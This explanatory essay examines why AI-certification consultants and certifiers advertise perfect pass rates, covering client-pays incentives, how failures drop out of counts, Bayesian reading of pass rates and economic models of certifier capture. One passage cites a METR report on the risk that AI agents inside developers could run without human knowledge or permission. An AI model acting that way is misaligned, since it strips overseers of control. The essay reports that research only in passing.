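# Perfect pass rates and the incentives of AI assurance providers

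## What a pass is and who pays for it

Organisations often have to show strangers that they meet some standard, and they usually do this by hiring an assurance provider. An assurance provider is any outside body, such as an auditor, certifier or evaluator, that checks a claim about an organisation or a system and reports the result. Its pass rate is the share of its completed assessments that end in a certificate or a clean opinion. Some providers advertise a pass rate of 100%.

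Certify Consulting prepares companies for certification to ISO 42001, an international standard from 2023 on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Its *ISO 42001 Implementation* advertises a "100% first-time audit pass rate" across more than 200 projects, and the firm advises buyers to ask every consultant for this rate. The projects span five standards, covering quality, medical devices, food safety and information security as well as AI, so the figure is weak evidence about AI certification in particular. Other firms make similar claims. risk3sixty's *ISO 42001 Compliance Programs* offers a "100% certification success rate", and the certifier A-LIGN repeats on its website the "100 percent pass rate" of AvISO, a consultancy that A-LIGN certified.

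These are mostly consultants' records, and a consultant does not decide who passes. It helps a client write policies, train staff and fix weaknesses, and then another firm judges the work. A consultant with a perfect record is like a tutor whose pupils have all passed, and that record also depends on how strictly the examiner marks. A certifier's perfect record means it has never failed anyone, which needs a different kind of explanation.

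### Who chooses, who pays and who oversees

The examiner here is a certification body, a firm that audits organisations against a standard and issues certificates. Accreditation bodies check and approve certification bodies. BSI, for example, holds accreditation for ISO 42001 from UKAS in Britain, RvA in the Netherlands and ANAB in the United States. Accreditation bodies sometimes watch an audit as it happens. AvISO's *We Passed* (2025) reports that ANAB witnessed A-LIGN's main audit of AvISO. Since January 2026 a single organisation, Global ACI, has managed the international arrangements for recognising accreditation, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*.

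Oversight runs down this chain, but the client at the bottom chooses the certification body, signs a contract with it and pays its fee. This is the client-pays arrangement. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015), the rulebook for certification bodies (ISO/IEC 17021-1), describes the client's payment as "a potential threat to impartiality". It also describes the risk of auditors reviewing their own work, trusting a familiar client too readily, or fearing that the client will replace them. The pressure is presumably greater when a certification body has fewer clients. Guidance from the Italian accreditation body, ACCREDIA (2019), singles out certification bodies with few clients or only one.

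Several rules are meant to limit the threat. A certification body may not sell consultancy on management systems, according to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 5* (2021). If a related firm has advised the client, the recognised remedy is to wait at least two years before certifying the client, according to European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality*. The auditors who visit the client do not make the final decision, and they must not suggest solutions to the faults they find. The client may object to a named auditor, and the certification body must change the team if the objection is valid.

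The ban on consultancy still allows some advice. ISO does not count generic information, such as "identifying improvement opportunities", as consultancy. BSI sells a pre-certification assessment alongside certification. None of these rules changes who pays for certification.

### From application to certificate

A client can start with an optional readiness review, in which reviewers compare its arrangements with the standard and point out gaps before the formal process begins, according to *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (2025) by Tamura, a manager at the assurance firm Schellman. The client then applies. The certification body reviews the application and may decline it, recording the reasons and informing the client, as summarised in IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021).

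Stage 1 is mostly a check of documents and readiness. For ISO 42001 it typically takes one or two days. The auditors list "areas of concern", weaknesses that could later become formal findings, and the client usually has four to twelve weeks to deal with them. A client with serious problems can take longer, though after six months it may have to repeat stage 1. The German certifier TÜV NORD has a stricter procedure for ISO 9001 and a dozen other standards. Its *Description of the certification process* (2026) requires the client to resolve all areas of concern before stage 2, and TÜV NORD ends the process if it cannot confirm that the client is ready.

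Stage 2 tests whether the system works in practice. Auditors interview staff, read records and watch processes, which takes roughly three to nine days for ISO 42001 and sometimes more. They record a nonconformity wherever the client does not meet a requirement. A nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Several minor ones about the same requirement can count as a major one, because together they may point to a systemic failure.

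Smithers' *Common ISO 9001 Certification Gaps (and How to Close Them)* says a first audit against ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, typically produces two to five minor findings. It adds that finding none can suggest a shallow audit.

The pass rate depends most on what happens after an auditor finds a nonconformity. A major nonconformity blocks the certificate only until the client corrects it and the certification body accepts the correction. For a minor one, a plan to correct it is enough. TÜV NORD gives clients six weeks to submit their analysis of causes and their corrective actions. Under the general rules, if the certification body cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of stage 2, it must carry out another stage 2 before it recommends certification. The certification body can refuse a certificate, but the procedure gives it many chances to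 postpone the decision first.

The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once each calendar year for a surveillance audit, which for ISO 42001 takes about a third as long as the initial audit. They audit the whole system again before the certificate expires.

### Opinions, and evaluations with no pass mark

A financial auditor issues an opinion instead of a certificate. A clean opinion means that the accounts are fairly presented in all material respects. The auditor can also qualify the opinion, give an adverse one, or decline to give any. SOC 2, a common form of report on how a service company protects its customers' data, follows the same pattern, and its fuller version lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions found. A clean SOC 2 report can therefore include recorded faults, whereas a certificate shows only that the client got one. The company under audit generally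 pays here too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that independence requirements for auditors are standard under the rules of the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, and proposes similar rules for AI.

Frontier AI evaluation is an outside assessment of the dangers or safeguards of the most capable AI models, or of their developers' practices. It often has no pass mark. The British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, wrote in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that its goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe'", and that it was neither a regulator nor responsible for companies' release decisions. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also gives a scientific reason: the field was "too nascent" for evaluations to work as certification.

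METR, an American nonprofit that studies AI agents, works in a similar way. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The report gives a written judgement about the level of risk and does not pass or fail any company.

The client-pays arrangement does not fit METR well either. METR relies on donations and takes no funding from AI companies, although it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. It still depends on the companies it evaluates for access. METR acknowledges that its reliance on good working relationships shaped the design of the exercise, including how hard it pushed back when companies wanted material removed.

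### How failures drop out of the count

Even where there is a pass mark, the pass rate depends on which applicants are counted. Suppose a certification body receives 100 applications in a year (the numbers are invented). It declines 5. Another 10 applicants withdraw after stage 1, when they see how much work remains, and 5 postpone stage 2 until the following year. The other 80 go through stage 2. Auditors find no major nonconformity at 60 of them and at least one at the other 20. Of those 20, 18 correct the faults and receive a certificate, while 2 give up before the body decides.

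| Method of counting | Passes | Total | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates per certification decision | 78 | 78 | 100% |
| Certificates per stage 2 audit | 78 | 80 | 97.5% |
| Certificates per application | 78 | 100 | 78% |
| Stage 2 audits with no major nonconformity | 60 | 80 | 75% |

This certification body has refused nobody after an audit, so it can truthfully advertise a 100% pass rate. A competitor with identical clients and auditors could publish the rate in the bottom row and look far stricter. Two providers' pass rates are comparable only if both count withdrawals, postponements and corrected faults the same way.

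The table also cannot show that a certificate counts as one full pass whatever its scope. A client with two factories, one of them in disorder, can apply for a certificate that covers only the other. IAS also lists a change of scope as something an audit team may settle when it draws its conclusions.

Certify Consulting's figure covers every client that the firm has "taken through a certification audit", which leaves out any client that stopped earlier. "First attempt" could mean that auditors found no major nonconformity at stage 2, or only that the client got its certificate without starting again.

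Outsiders can rarely recalculate a pass rate. ISO includes refusal among the decisions a certification body can make, but the certification statuses it says the public should be able to look up range from granting to withdrawal and don't include refusal. The public directory described in BSI's *Certification Business Policy* also omits refusals, showing whether a certificate is current, suspended or withdrawn in the last month. Someone with enough patience could count BSI's certificates, but not the organisations that sought one without getting it.

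Frontier AI evaluation can have the same gap. In METR's 2026 exercise, each company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information.

### Remediation, client selection and leniency

A pass rate at or near 100% can come about in three ways, and they can operate together.

Remediation means that somebody finds the faults and the client corrects them before the decision. Providers mean remediation when they present their record as competence. Certify Consulting writes that its record is "not luck" and that clients pass because they prepare carefully, audit themselves candidly and fix whatever an auditor might object to before the audit starts. This is plausible on its face, since a client that has been through a readiness review, a stage 1 audit and several weeks of repairs ought to pass, and the procedure exists partly to help clients do so.

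Client selection means that only companies likely to pass apply, or that the provider accepts only those. It can happen without anyone intending it. Certify Consulting estimates the total cost of an ISO 42001 project at $25,000 to more than $105,000, with 200 to 1,500 or more hours of staff time, and few companies would spend that much on a certificate they didn't expect to get. TÜV NORD's rule against taking unready clients into stage 2 is also a sensible form of selection. A consultant can select clients simply by turning away a company that seems unlikely to pass.

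Leniency means that the standard is low or that the assurance provider does not apply it. Leniency is the explanation that worries people who rely on certificates, because it produces false passes, which are passes given to those who do not meet the standard. A false pass does not prove leniency, however, because auditors look at samples and even a strict one will miss some faults. ISO cautions that an audit is therefore no guarantee of full conformity.

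A consultant issues no verdict, but it can benefit from the leniency of the certification bodies that do. If its clients choose bodies that rarely object, its record improves whether or not its advice does. Choosing or changing the assurance provider to get a better verdict is known as opinion shopping. Some procedures guard against its crudest form. For example, TÜV NORD will not take over a certificate that it knows another certification body has suspended.

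## What a pass rate can and cannot show

A buyer cannot tell from a 100% pass rate whether it results from client selection, remediation or leniency. To judge a particular certified firm, the buyer needs to know the separate pass rates for firms that meet the standard and firms that do not.

### What a certificate adds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines these two numbers. It is simplest in terms of odds. If 300 of 1,000 applicants meet a standard and 700 do not, the odds that an applicant picked at random meets it are 300 to 700, or about 0.43. Once the applicant has passed, the odds are:

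odds after a pass = odds among applicants × P(pass | meets) / P(pass | does not)

Here P(pass | meets) is the probability that a firm passes given that it meets the standard. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The further it is above 1, the more strongly a pass indicates that the firm meets the standard.

Britain's MOT, a roadworthiness test that most cars must take every year, is a real example. For VOSA's *MOT Compliance Survey (MCS) 2010/11* (2011), government examiners visited randomly chosen testing stations and re-examined one recently tested car at each. The results for 1,792 cars were as follows.

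| Examiners' finding | Station passed the car | Station failed the car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the standard | 809 | 29 | 838 |
| Did not meet it | 193 | 761 | 954 |

Sound cars passed 97% of the time and unsound ones 20% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 4.8. A pass therefore raised the probability that a car was sound from 47% to 81%. This made it useful evidence, even though nearly one in five passes went to an unsound car. The calculation assumes that the government examiners were always right and that no fault developed between the two tests.

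Suppose that sound and unsound firms both apply to a certification body and all of them pass. Both kinds of firm pass with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds that an applicant is sound. If sound firms are more likely to apply, a certificate may still help a buyer tell applicants from firms that never applied, but the buyer could learn the same thing from the application without an audit.

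If only sound firms apply, nobody can estimate how likely an unsound firm is to pass, because none has ever been audited. The certification body's record would be the same whether its audits could catch every unsound firm or none. Auditing more sound firms would not help.

### Three markets with the same pass rate

Suppose 300 of 1,000 firms meet the standard. A provider could still pass every applicant in three ways. Under client selection, only those 300 apply. Under leniency, all 1,000 apply and the provider passes them as they are. Under remediation, all 1,000 apply and the 700 that fall short correct their faults before the decision.

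| Explanation | Certificates | Pass rate | Firms with faults at the first visit | Expected failures if an inspector re-checks 50 certified firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client selection | 300 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Leniency | 1,000 | 100% | 700, though the auditor may record few or none | 35 |
| Remediation | 1,000 | 100% | 700 | 0 |

Re-inspecting certified firms reveals leniency, because 70% of the certificates in the lenient market are false passes. It cannot distinguish selection from remediation, because in both cases every certified firm is sound by the time the inspector arrives. Findings from the auditors' first visits can distinguish the two, because auditors find faults at 70% of clients under remediation and at none under selection.

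Some inspection schemes already publish first-visit findings. DVSA's *MOT testing data for Great Britain* gives an initial fail rate, for vehicles as their owners brought them in, and a final fail rate, which leaves out vehicles repaired on the spot. *Summary of annual tests for lorries, buses and trailers* (2025) gives both rates too. Between April and June 2025, the initial fail rate for British lorries was 10.4% and the final rate was 7.1%, because 3,705 lorries, almost a third of those that initially failed, passed after a repair. A certification body could likewise report how many clients had a major nonconformity at stage 2 and how many of those later received a certificate.

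First-visit findings have two weaknesses. First, the auditor who records them may be lenient, so clean findings could reflect leniency as well as the selection of sound clients. Second, a consultant may find and fix its clients' faults before the first visit, as Certify Consulting says it does, so that they look as though they had been sound all along. To detect those repairs, an outsider would need the consultant's notes on each client's condition at the start.

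Most real providers presumably certify a mixture of sound firms, firms that corrected their faults, and firms that passed with their faults unchanged. Suppose 500 firms apply and 300 are sound. Of the other 200, 150 correct their faults and 50 pass unchanged, so the pass rate is 100%. Accurate first-visit records would show faults at 40% of applicants, and re-inspection would show them at 10% of certified firms. An outsider could work out from those two figures that three quarters of the faulty applicants had made repairs and a quarter had received false passes.

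### How much an unbroken record proves

Many providers have only a short record. If a certification body's true refusal rate is r, the probability of completing 60 audits without a refusal is (1 − r)^60, which falls to 5% when r is 4.9%. A record of no refusals in 60 audits is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a refusal rate of nearly 5%.

Drug-safety researchers use a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three. After n cases without an event, the upper limit is about 3/n, so for 200 audits without a refusal it is about 1.5%. Medical writers have discussed the rule since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

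The limit applies to re-inspections too. Finding no failures among 50 certified firms is consistent with a false-pass share as high as almost 6%. An inspector can detect gross leniency with a much smaller sample. If 70% of certificates were false, five firms picked at random would all prove sound only about once in 400 attempts.

A tight limit on the refusal rate offers little reassurance if nobody looked for faults. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" in a drug trial to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part, and for how long. Similarly, an auditor who never examines the files will never refuse anyone, and a thousand more audits would only make the estimate of that auditor's refusal rate more precise.

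A long unbroken record of passes can even count against a provider. Suppose a buyer believes that 19 in 20 certification bodies are strict and would refuse 10% of their ordinary applicants, while the remaining one in 20 passes everybody. A strict body would pass 60 such applicants in a row only 0.18% of the time. After seeing 60 straight passes, the buyer should put the odds at about 29 to 1 that this body passes everybody.

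That conclusion holds only if the buyer considered just two possibilities. A strict body whose clients are all sound would also pass 60 out of 60, and so would one whose clients all repair their faults in time. The record makes it very unlikely that a strict body examined ordinary clients who had not repaired their faults, but it does not change the relative odds the buyer already gave the other explanations.

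Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same effect in police line-ups. In their model, a small share of line-ups are so badly run that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If that share is 1% and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. If the share is one in 10,000, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three, because agreement among ten suggests that the line-up was badly run. They also cite an ancient Jewish rule under which a defendant went free if the judges condemned him unanimously.

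The same argument applies to a client that collects clean reports from several assurance providers. If the providers may all be trying to please that client, each extra report adds less evidence than one from an independent examiner would, and past some point it may add none.

### Five checks that can separate the explanations

Other evidence is necessary to tell whether a perfect pass rate results from client selection, remediation or leniency. Five kinds of check are available, and the three explanations would lead to different results on most of them.

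| Check | Client selection | Remediation | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-checks: a second, independent measurement of what the auditor reported | Few failures | Few failures, unless clients let the repairs lapse | Many failures |
| Planted faults: known failures submitted to the provider | No clear prediction, since real clients never test the examiner | Provider catches the fault and asks for a correction | Provider misses or excuses the fault |
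| Results bunched just inside the limit | Little bunching | Bunching possible, with real improvements behind it | Bunching without real improvements |
| Clients switching after bad verdicts | Rare, because bad verdicts are rare | Clients mostly stay and make repairs | Clients leave strict providers and pass elsewhere unchanged |
| Later outcomes, such as accidents or breaches | Better than at other firms, both before and after certification | Improve around the time of certification | No better than at similar uncertified firms |

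Back-checks are the most direct of the five. In Gujarat, India, for example, researchers had pollution measured again at factories that auditors had already reported on. A fault found in a back-check may have appeared after the audit. The American rule for checking the private bodies that accredit health facilities for Medicare, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, counts a fault against the accreditor only if it was reasonable to conclude that the fault existed at the accreditor's last visit.

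The same rule shows how much the result depends on the denominator. In its worked example, state inspectors visit 200 accredited facilities and find 60 seriously deficient. The accreditor had found comparable problems at only 22 of them. It missed 38 of 60, or 63%, but the official "rate of disparity" divides the 38 by all 200 facilities and comes to 19%. If only 20 facilities had been deficient and the accreditor had missed the same proportion, the official rate would have been about 6%, even though the accreditor had done no better. GAO's *Medicare* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, warned that the measure then used for hospitals could "mask problems" with their accreditor's performance.

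Press summaries can make the same mistake. What Car?'s *MOT testers pass 2.9 million unroadworthy cars* reports that 10.7% of cars that passed their MOT in 2023–24 should have failed. It also gives 3.0% for wrongful fails and 13.7% for all errors. Since the first two figures add up to the third, they are probably shares of all 1,487 cars retested, in which case more than 10.7% of passes were false. In VOSA's earlier survey, the 193 false passes were 19.3% of passes but 10.8% of all cars retested, almost the same as the 2023–24 figure.

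Back-checking only certified firms leaves another gap. Had VOSA's examiners looked only at cars that passed, they would have found the 193 false passes but missed the 761 unsound cars the stations had caught, and could not have calculated the likelihood ratio. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. Only men with high readings get a biopsy, so doctors know little about how many men with low readings have the disease. For a certification body that refuses nobody, the missing cases are the clients who withdrew.

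Investigators can measure P(pass | does not), the probability that a submission passes when it does not meet the standard, by submitting products they know should fail. Client selection hides this probability in ordinary pass rates. GAO submitted 20 bogus products to Energy Star, the American energy-efficiency label, and obtained certification for 15, including a gas-powered alarm clock. The programme rejected two and did not respond to three. Energy Star relied mostly on manufacturers certifying themselves at the time, so the test revealed a lack of examination more than lenient examiners.

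Bunching just inside a limit is harder to interpret, because a client who is paying for improvements may stop as soon as it reaches the limit. Two studies of the same Irish scheme reached opposite conclusions for this reason. Assessors in the scheme grade the energy efficiency of homes on a 15-step scale, using software that shows the grade as they enter the data. In *The Effect of Energy Efficiency Labeling*, Hyland, Alberini and Lyons (2016) studied 77,444 homes sold between 2010 and early 2015 and found that ratings clustered just inside the grade limits. The clustering was strongest among existing homes, which builders could not have designed to reach a grade. They concluded that assessors were most likely being generous to homeowners in the hope of repeat business.

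In *Bunching of residential building energy performance certificates at threshold values*, Collins and Curtis (2018) found that the ratings of homes given grants for energy improvements clustered at grade thresholds after the work but not before it. They inferred that owners had aimed for a particular grade, but the comparison cannot rule out lenient assessors. The assessor estimated the "before" rating while assessing the finished work, and the grant did not depend on the "before" rating, so a lenient assessor had a reason to be generous only with the "after" rating. In their slides, *Distortions in the distribution of BERs*, Collins and Curtis write that low-energy lighting "is manipulated and is difficult to audit" and that good and bad intent are hard to tell apart. Re-measuring a sample of homes just inside the limits would help to show whether assessors were lenient.

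How often customers leave after a fail shows how much pressure a provider is under to pass them. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) found that Californian drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage where their car had passed its emissions test than to one where it had failed. Garages' overall failure rates also affected demand. But a driver who leaves after a fail may think the verdict was wrong, so switching is evidence of leniency only if the unrepaired car then passes somewhere else.

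Later outcomes matter most to people who rely on certificates, but they are slow to arrive and many things besides certification affect them. Certified firms would do better than uncertified ones whether they fixed problems to get certified or were already better, so a comparison made only after certification cannot separate the two explanations. Researchers need figures from before certification to see whether the firms improved.

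### Why a low pass rate does not prove rigour

A provider's refusals are evidence of rigour only if they go mainly to clients that deserve to fail. A provider that failed half its clients by coin toss would have a pass rate of 50% but a likelihood ratio of 1, the same as a provider that passed everyone.

In *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?*, Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2006) found that driving examiners in Delhi failed many applicants regardless of how well they drove. This pushed people to hire agents, who bribed the officials so that applicants could skip the exam. The researchers offered one group of applicants a bonus for getting a licence quickly and gave another group driving lessons, then later gave participants their own surprise driving test. According to the World Bank's *Does corruption produce unsafe drivers?*, 69% of the bonus group failed this test. The group with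 lessons drove better but was 29 percentage points less likely than the bonus group to get a licence.

A low pass rate can also reflect poor applicants or an examiner who profits from failures, as a garage that sells repairs might. An examiner with a low pass rate can still be lenient. The British testing stations in VOSA's survey failed 44% of cars but still passed one in five of the cars that should have failed.

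## Economic models of certifiers paid by their clients

A certifier that takes bribes might pass everyone, but economists have described markets in which an honest one would too. Their models usually have a seller, buyers and a certifier. Buyers cannot see the product's quality, so they pay what they expect it to be worth. The certifier charges a fee, normally to the seller, to inspect the product and tell buyers something about it. For a management-system certificate, the seller is the certified company and the buyers are its customers. The models differ mainly in whether the certifier can lie, whether sellers can hide bad results, and whether buyers ever learn the truth.

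### Passing nearly everyone without lying

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier with no competitors that chooses how much of what it learns to reveal. Sellers know their own quality, and the certifier never lies. In a class of such markets, the certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

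Suppose that quality, measured by what a fully informed buyer would pay, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without a certifier, every product sells for the average, 0.5. A certifier then offers a certificate to any seller who pays slightly less than 0.5. If nearly all sellers buy one, certified products still sell for about 0.5, while buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless. Each seller therefore pays the certifier almost all its revenue, and buyers know no more than before. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) works through a case like this, in which every seller except the very worst buys the certificate.

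This certifier has a pass rate of essentially 100%. Its standard is lenient enough to exclude almost nobody, but the certifier gives no false passes because everyone it certifies meets that standard. Re-inspecting its clients against the same standard would therefore find nothing wrong, so an investigator would have to assess whether the standard itself was worth meeting.

Lizzeri's result depends on some restrictive assumptions. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, point out that certification in the model changes who gets the money but not how much value the market creates, and that the certifier cannot charge different prices for different certificates. They find that without that limit on prices, full disclosure would be the most profitable policy.

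Celik and Strausz reach a less comforting conclusion when sellers are only partly sure of their own quality. Their certifier offers a menu of contracts at different prices, and buyers can infer what a seller knows from the contract it picks. The certifier limits how informative its tests are, even when testing costs it nothing. A more informative test in the contract for weak sellers would also attract strong sellers, who are more likely to do well on it, so the certifier would have to leave strong sellers more profit to keep them in their own contract. In some cases, the certifier earns the most by offering no informative test.

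DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, model a seller who doesn't know the product's quality but can pay for a test and decide whether to disclose the result. They find that sellers end up with the test and disclosure policy that minimize the value of a product with no disclosed result. Simple pass/fail tests are then likely to dominate the market. Intuitively, dividing the passes into gold and silver raises the price of some products and lowers the price of others but leaves the average unchanged, so a seller who doesn't yet know which grade it will get has no reason to pay extra for the distinction.

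In this model, a regulator could improve matters by raising the standard, which would also reduce wasteful spending on tests. A monopoly certifier also sets a higher standard, but its aim is revenue and it tests fewer sellers. In either case, if sellers publish only their passes, buyers will see only passes, whatever the failure rate.

### Rejections that buyers never see

*Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) examines certifiers that apply their standards truthfully but keep rejections secret. Products in the model are of high, low or "abysmal" quality, and sellers don't initially know which they have. A strict certifier passes only high-quality products, while a lenient one also passes low-quality ones.

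In a hypothetical market of 100 products, 30 are high quality, 50 are low quality and 20 are abysmal. All the sellers try the strict certifier first, which passes 30 products. The sellers of the other 70 then try the lenient certifier, which passes 50. The remaining 20 products never reach the market. Buyers see 80 certificates and no refusals, although the strict certifier refused 70% of its applicants and the lenient one refused 29%.

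Buyers who expect this sequence will treat a certificate from the lenient certifier as a sign of an earlier rejection. They would be right in this example, since none of its 50 certificates went to a high-quality product. A seller who went straight to the lenient certifier would face the same suspicion, which gives sellers another reason to try the strict one first. If all 100 had started with the lenient certifier, 30 of its 80 passes would have gone to high-quality products and the suspicion would be much weaker. The time a second application takes and the chance that buyers will hear about the rejection anyway both discourage rejected sellers from moving to a more lenient certifier.

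Sellers want their rejections kept secret. A strict certifier with market power has its own reason to hide them, because secrecy increases the stigma of going to its lenient rivals. According to Farhi and colleagues, forcing certifiers to publish rejections would benefit sellers as a group but leave buyers less informed about quality. Buyers can lose information if sellers avoid the risk of a public rejection by going straight to the lenient certifier, whose pass does not separate high quality from low.

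A certifier can also keep rejections hidden by letting clients withdraw before it issues a decision. Farhi and colleagues quote the legal scholar John Coffee on credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. In his account, an agency would charge one fee to explain its model and indicate the likely rating, and a second to deliver the rating if the client still wanted it. A readiness review before an ISO audit gives a client a similar chance to withdraw, though it also gives the client time to fix problems.

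*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models opinion shopping by issuers, the borrowers who pay agencies to rate their bonds. The 2010 version combines three problems: agencies can understate risk to win business, issuers can buy only the most favourable rating, and some investors take ratings at face value. In the model, agencies inflate ratings more when many investors are trusting and when a damaged reputation would cost the agencies little. They also inflate ratings more in booms than in recessions.

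Shopping can mislead trusting buyers even if every examiner is honest. If an unsound product has a 20% chance of passing any one examination by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, its chance of at least one pass is 36% with two examiners and 67% with five. A wary buyer could allow for this only if they knew how many examiners the seller had approached. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* analyses the case in which investors don't know this.

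Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay before the agency suggests a rating, and that agencies disclose every rating they produce. With advance payment, an agency doesn't have to offer a good rating to earn its fee, and disclosure stops issuers from hiding bad ratings. However, even under both rules, an agency that gives a client a bad rating can still lose that client's next contract.

### Future fees and the client base

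The best-known argument about auditors' independence, which the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo made in two 1981 papers, centers on the next contract. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets it out step by step. Auditing a new client is expensive at first because the auditor has to learn how the client works. Auditors compete for the contract by bidding less than the first year will cost them, then recover the loss from later fees. They collect those fees only if the client stays, so the client can get a better verdict by threatening to leave.

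An auditor with many clients also has a reason to resist pressure from any one of them, because the others may leave if they find out it compromised an audit. Their future fees act as a bond against misconduct, so DeAngelo expected larger audit firms to be more independent.

Suppose a client brings an assurance provider a margin of 30 a year, in thousands of dollars, and would otherwise stay for five years. If failing the client creates an 80% chance of losing it, a fail costs the provider an average of

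30 × 5 × 0.8 = 120

If outsiders detect 5% of false passes, the penalty for being caught must exceed

120 / 0.05 = 2,400

to deter a provider that cares only about money. That is 80 years' margin from this client. If detection rose to 20%, a penalty of just over 600 would be enough.

The risk of losing other clients can serve as the penalty. Each is worth 150 over five years, so if a scandal would drive all of them away, the provider needs more than 16 to have more than 2,400 at stake. If a scandal would drive away only one in ten, it needs more than 160. These numbers don't depend on the margin, because halving every client's fees would halve both the temptation and the amount at stake. If one client were worth ten ordinary ones, the provider would need ten times as many other clients to offset the temptation it creates.

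Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, explains why an auditor's leniency toward one client would matter to the others. An honest company buys an audit to show that its finances are sound, and the report loses value if the auditor is found to have been lenient with another client. But changing auditors is costly, so some clients will stay and demand lower fees.

Simunic and Stein criticized DeAngelo's argument, objecting that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing and that the link between the bond and the discovery of faults was vague. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defined quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting and reports it. Fear of exposure gives an auditor a good reason to report a known fault, but the auditor can also avoid trouble with the client by not looking very hard.

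The people who decide whether to pass a client may also bear little of the loss from a scandal. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) examined the local offices of the five largest American accounting firms. Measured by clients' sales, each firm's biggest client made up less than 0.2% of its national total, but the average client made up about 8% of the total at the office that signed its audit report. Losing a client could mean job cuts and lower pay at that office, while the damage from a scandal would be spread across the whole firm.

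A more serious problem is that a provider can forfeit its bond only once. Suppose exposure would cost it 3,000. One false pass then has an expected cost of 150, more than the 120 it protects, so the provider should refuse. But 20 false passes protect 2,400. If detections are independent, the chance that at least one is detected is 64%, and the expected cost is about 1,925. With these numbers, leniency becomes profitable at 11 false passes. Reputation can therefore deter an occasional false pass without deterring a policy of passing everyone. Fines or damages for each false pass would fix this, because the penalty would grow with the number of offences.

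Large auditors might instead be careful because they have more money to lose in lawsuits. *Audit Quality and Auditor Size* (1999) found more support for this explanation than for reputation.

### When reputation can stop bribery

In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) asked when reputation alone would stop a certifier from selling false certificates, a practice economists call capture. In the model, a new seller arrives each period with a product of quality between 0 and 1. The certifier can inspect it for a published fee and announce its exact quality, or secretly offer the top certificate for a bribe. Buyers discover the true quality when they use the product, and after one false certificate they never trust that certifier again.

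The certifier stays honest if its future profits are worth at least as much as the largest bribe a seller would offer. At a fee of 0.25, the most profitable fee when inspection costs nothing, only sellers with quality above 0.5 apply, so uncertified products have an average quality of 0.25 and sell for that. A poor seller would pay up to 0.75 for a top certificate, which would let it sell for 1. Honest work earns the certifier an average of 0.125 a period, so its future must be worth at least six periods' profit. If money loses 10% of its value with each period of delay, the future is worth nine periods' profit, or 1.125, so the certifier stays honest. Every applicant in this honest market gets a certificate because poor sellers don't apply, which is an example of client selection.

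Low fees are a warning sign in this example, because at a fee of 0.10 the certifier would take the bribe. It would refuse only if its future were worth more than 11 periods' profit. Strausz also found that an honest certifier may have to charge more than the most profitable fee. A higher fee keeps more decent products out of certification, which raises the price of uncertified products and leaves poor sellers with less to gain from a bribe. The effect is small here, since the safest fee, about 0.29, reduces the required future value only from 6 periods' profit to 5.8.

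Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, found that a certifier can also protect its honesty by revealing less. In one version, some good products randomly receive the lower of two certificates, which makes the lower certificate more valuable and the top one less worth bribing for. Full disclosure is both honest and most profitable for certifiers that put enough weight on future profits. Those that put somewhat less weight on them can stay honest only by issuing vaguer certificates, so a vague certificate does not by itself show that a certifier is lenient.

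Strausz's conclusions depend heavily on buyers always discovering false certificates. If they discovered only 5%, deterring a bribe of 0.75 would take roughly 15 in future profits, or 120 periods' worth. Reputation is enough when the certifier has much more to lose than one client can offer, and when buyers soon learn that a certificate was false, blame the certifier and take their business elsewhere. Buyers seem unlikely to do this with many management-system certificates. Faults may surface rarely or late, since a company can operate for years with poor safeguards before anything goes wrong. Buyers may also be unable to tell a missed fault from bad luck, or may check only that a certificate exists.

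The two reputation arguments can also lead to opposite conclusions about consulting, because future income supports honesty only if the auditor would lose it for being caught in dishonesty and not for being strict. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 separated auditing from consulting in the United States. Strausz warned that this could make capture more likely, because it reduces the future income that an honest auditor stands to lose. DeAngelo's reasoning suggests the opposite when the consulting income comes from the audited client, since a strict verdict would put that income at risk too.

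### Whether buyers should pay instead

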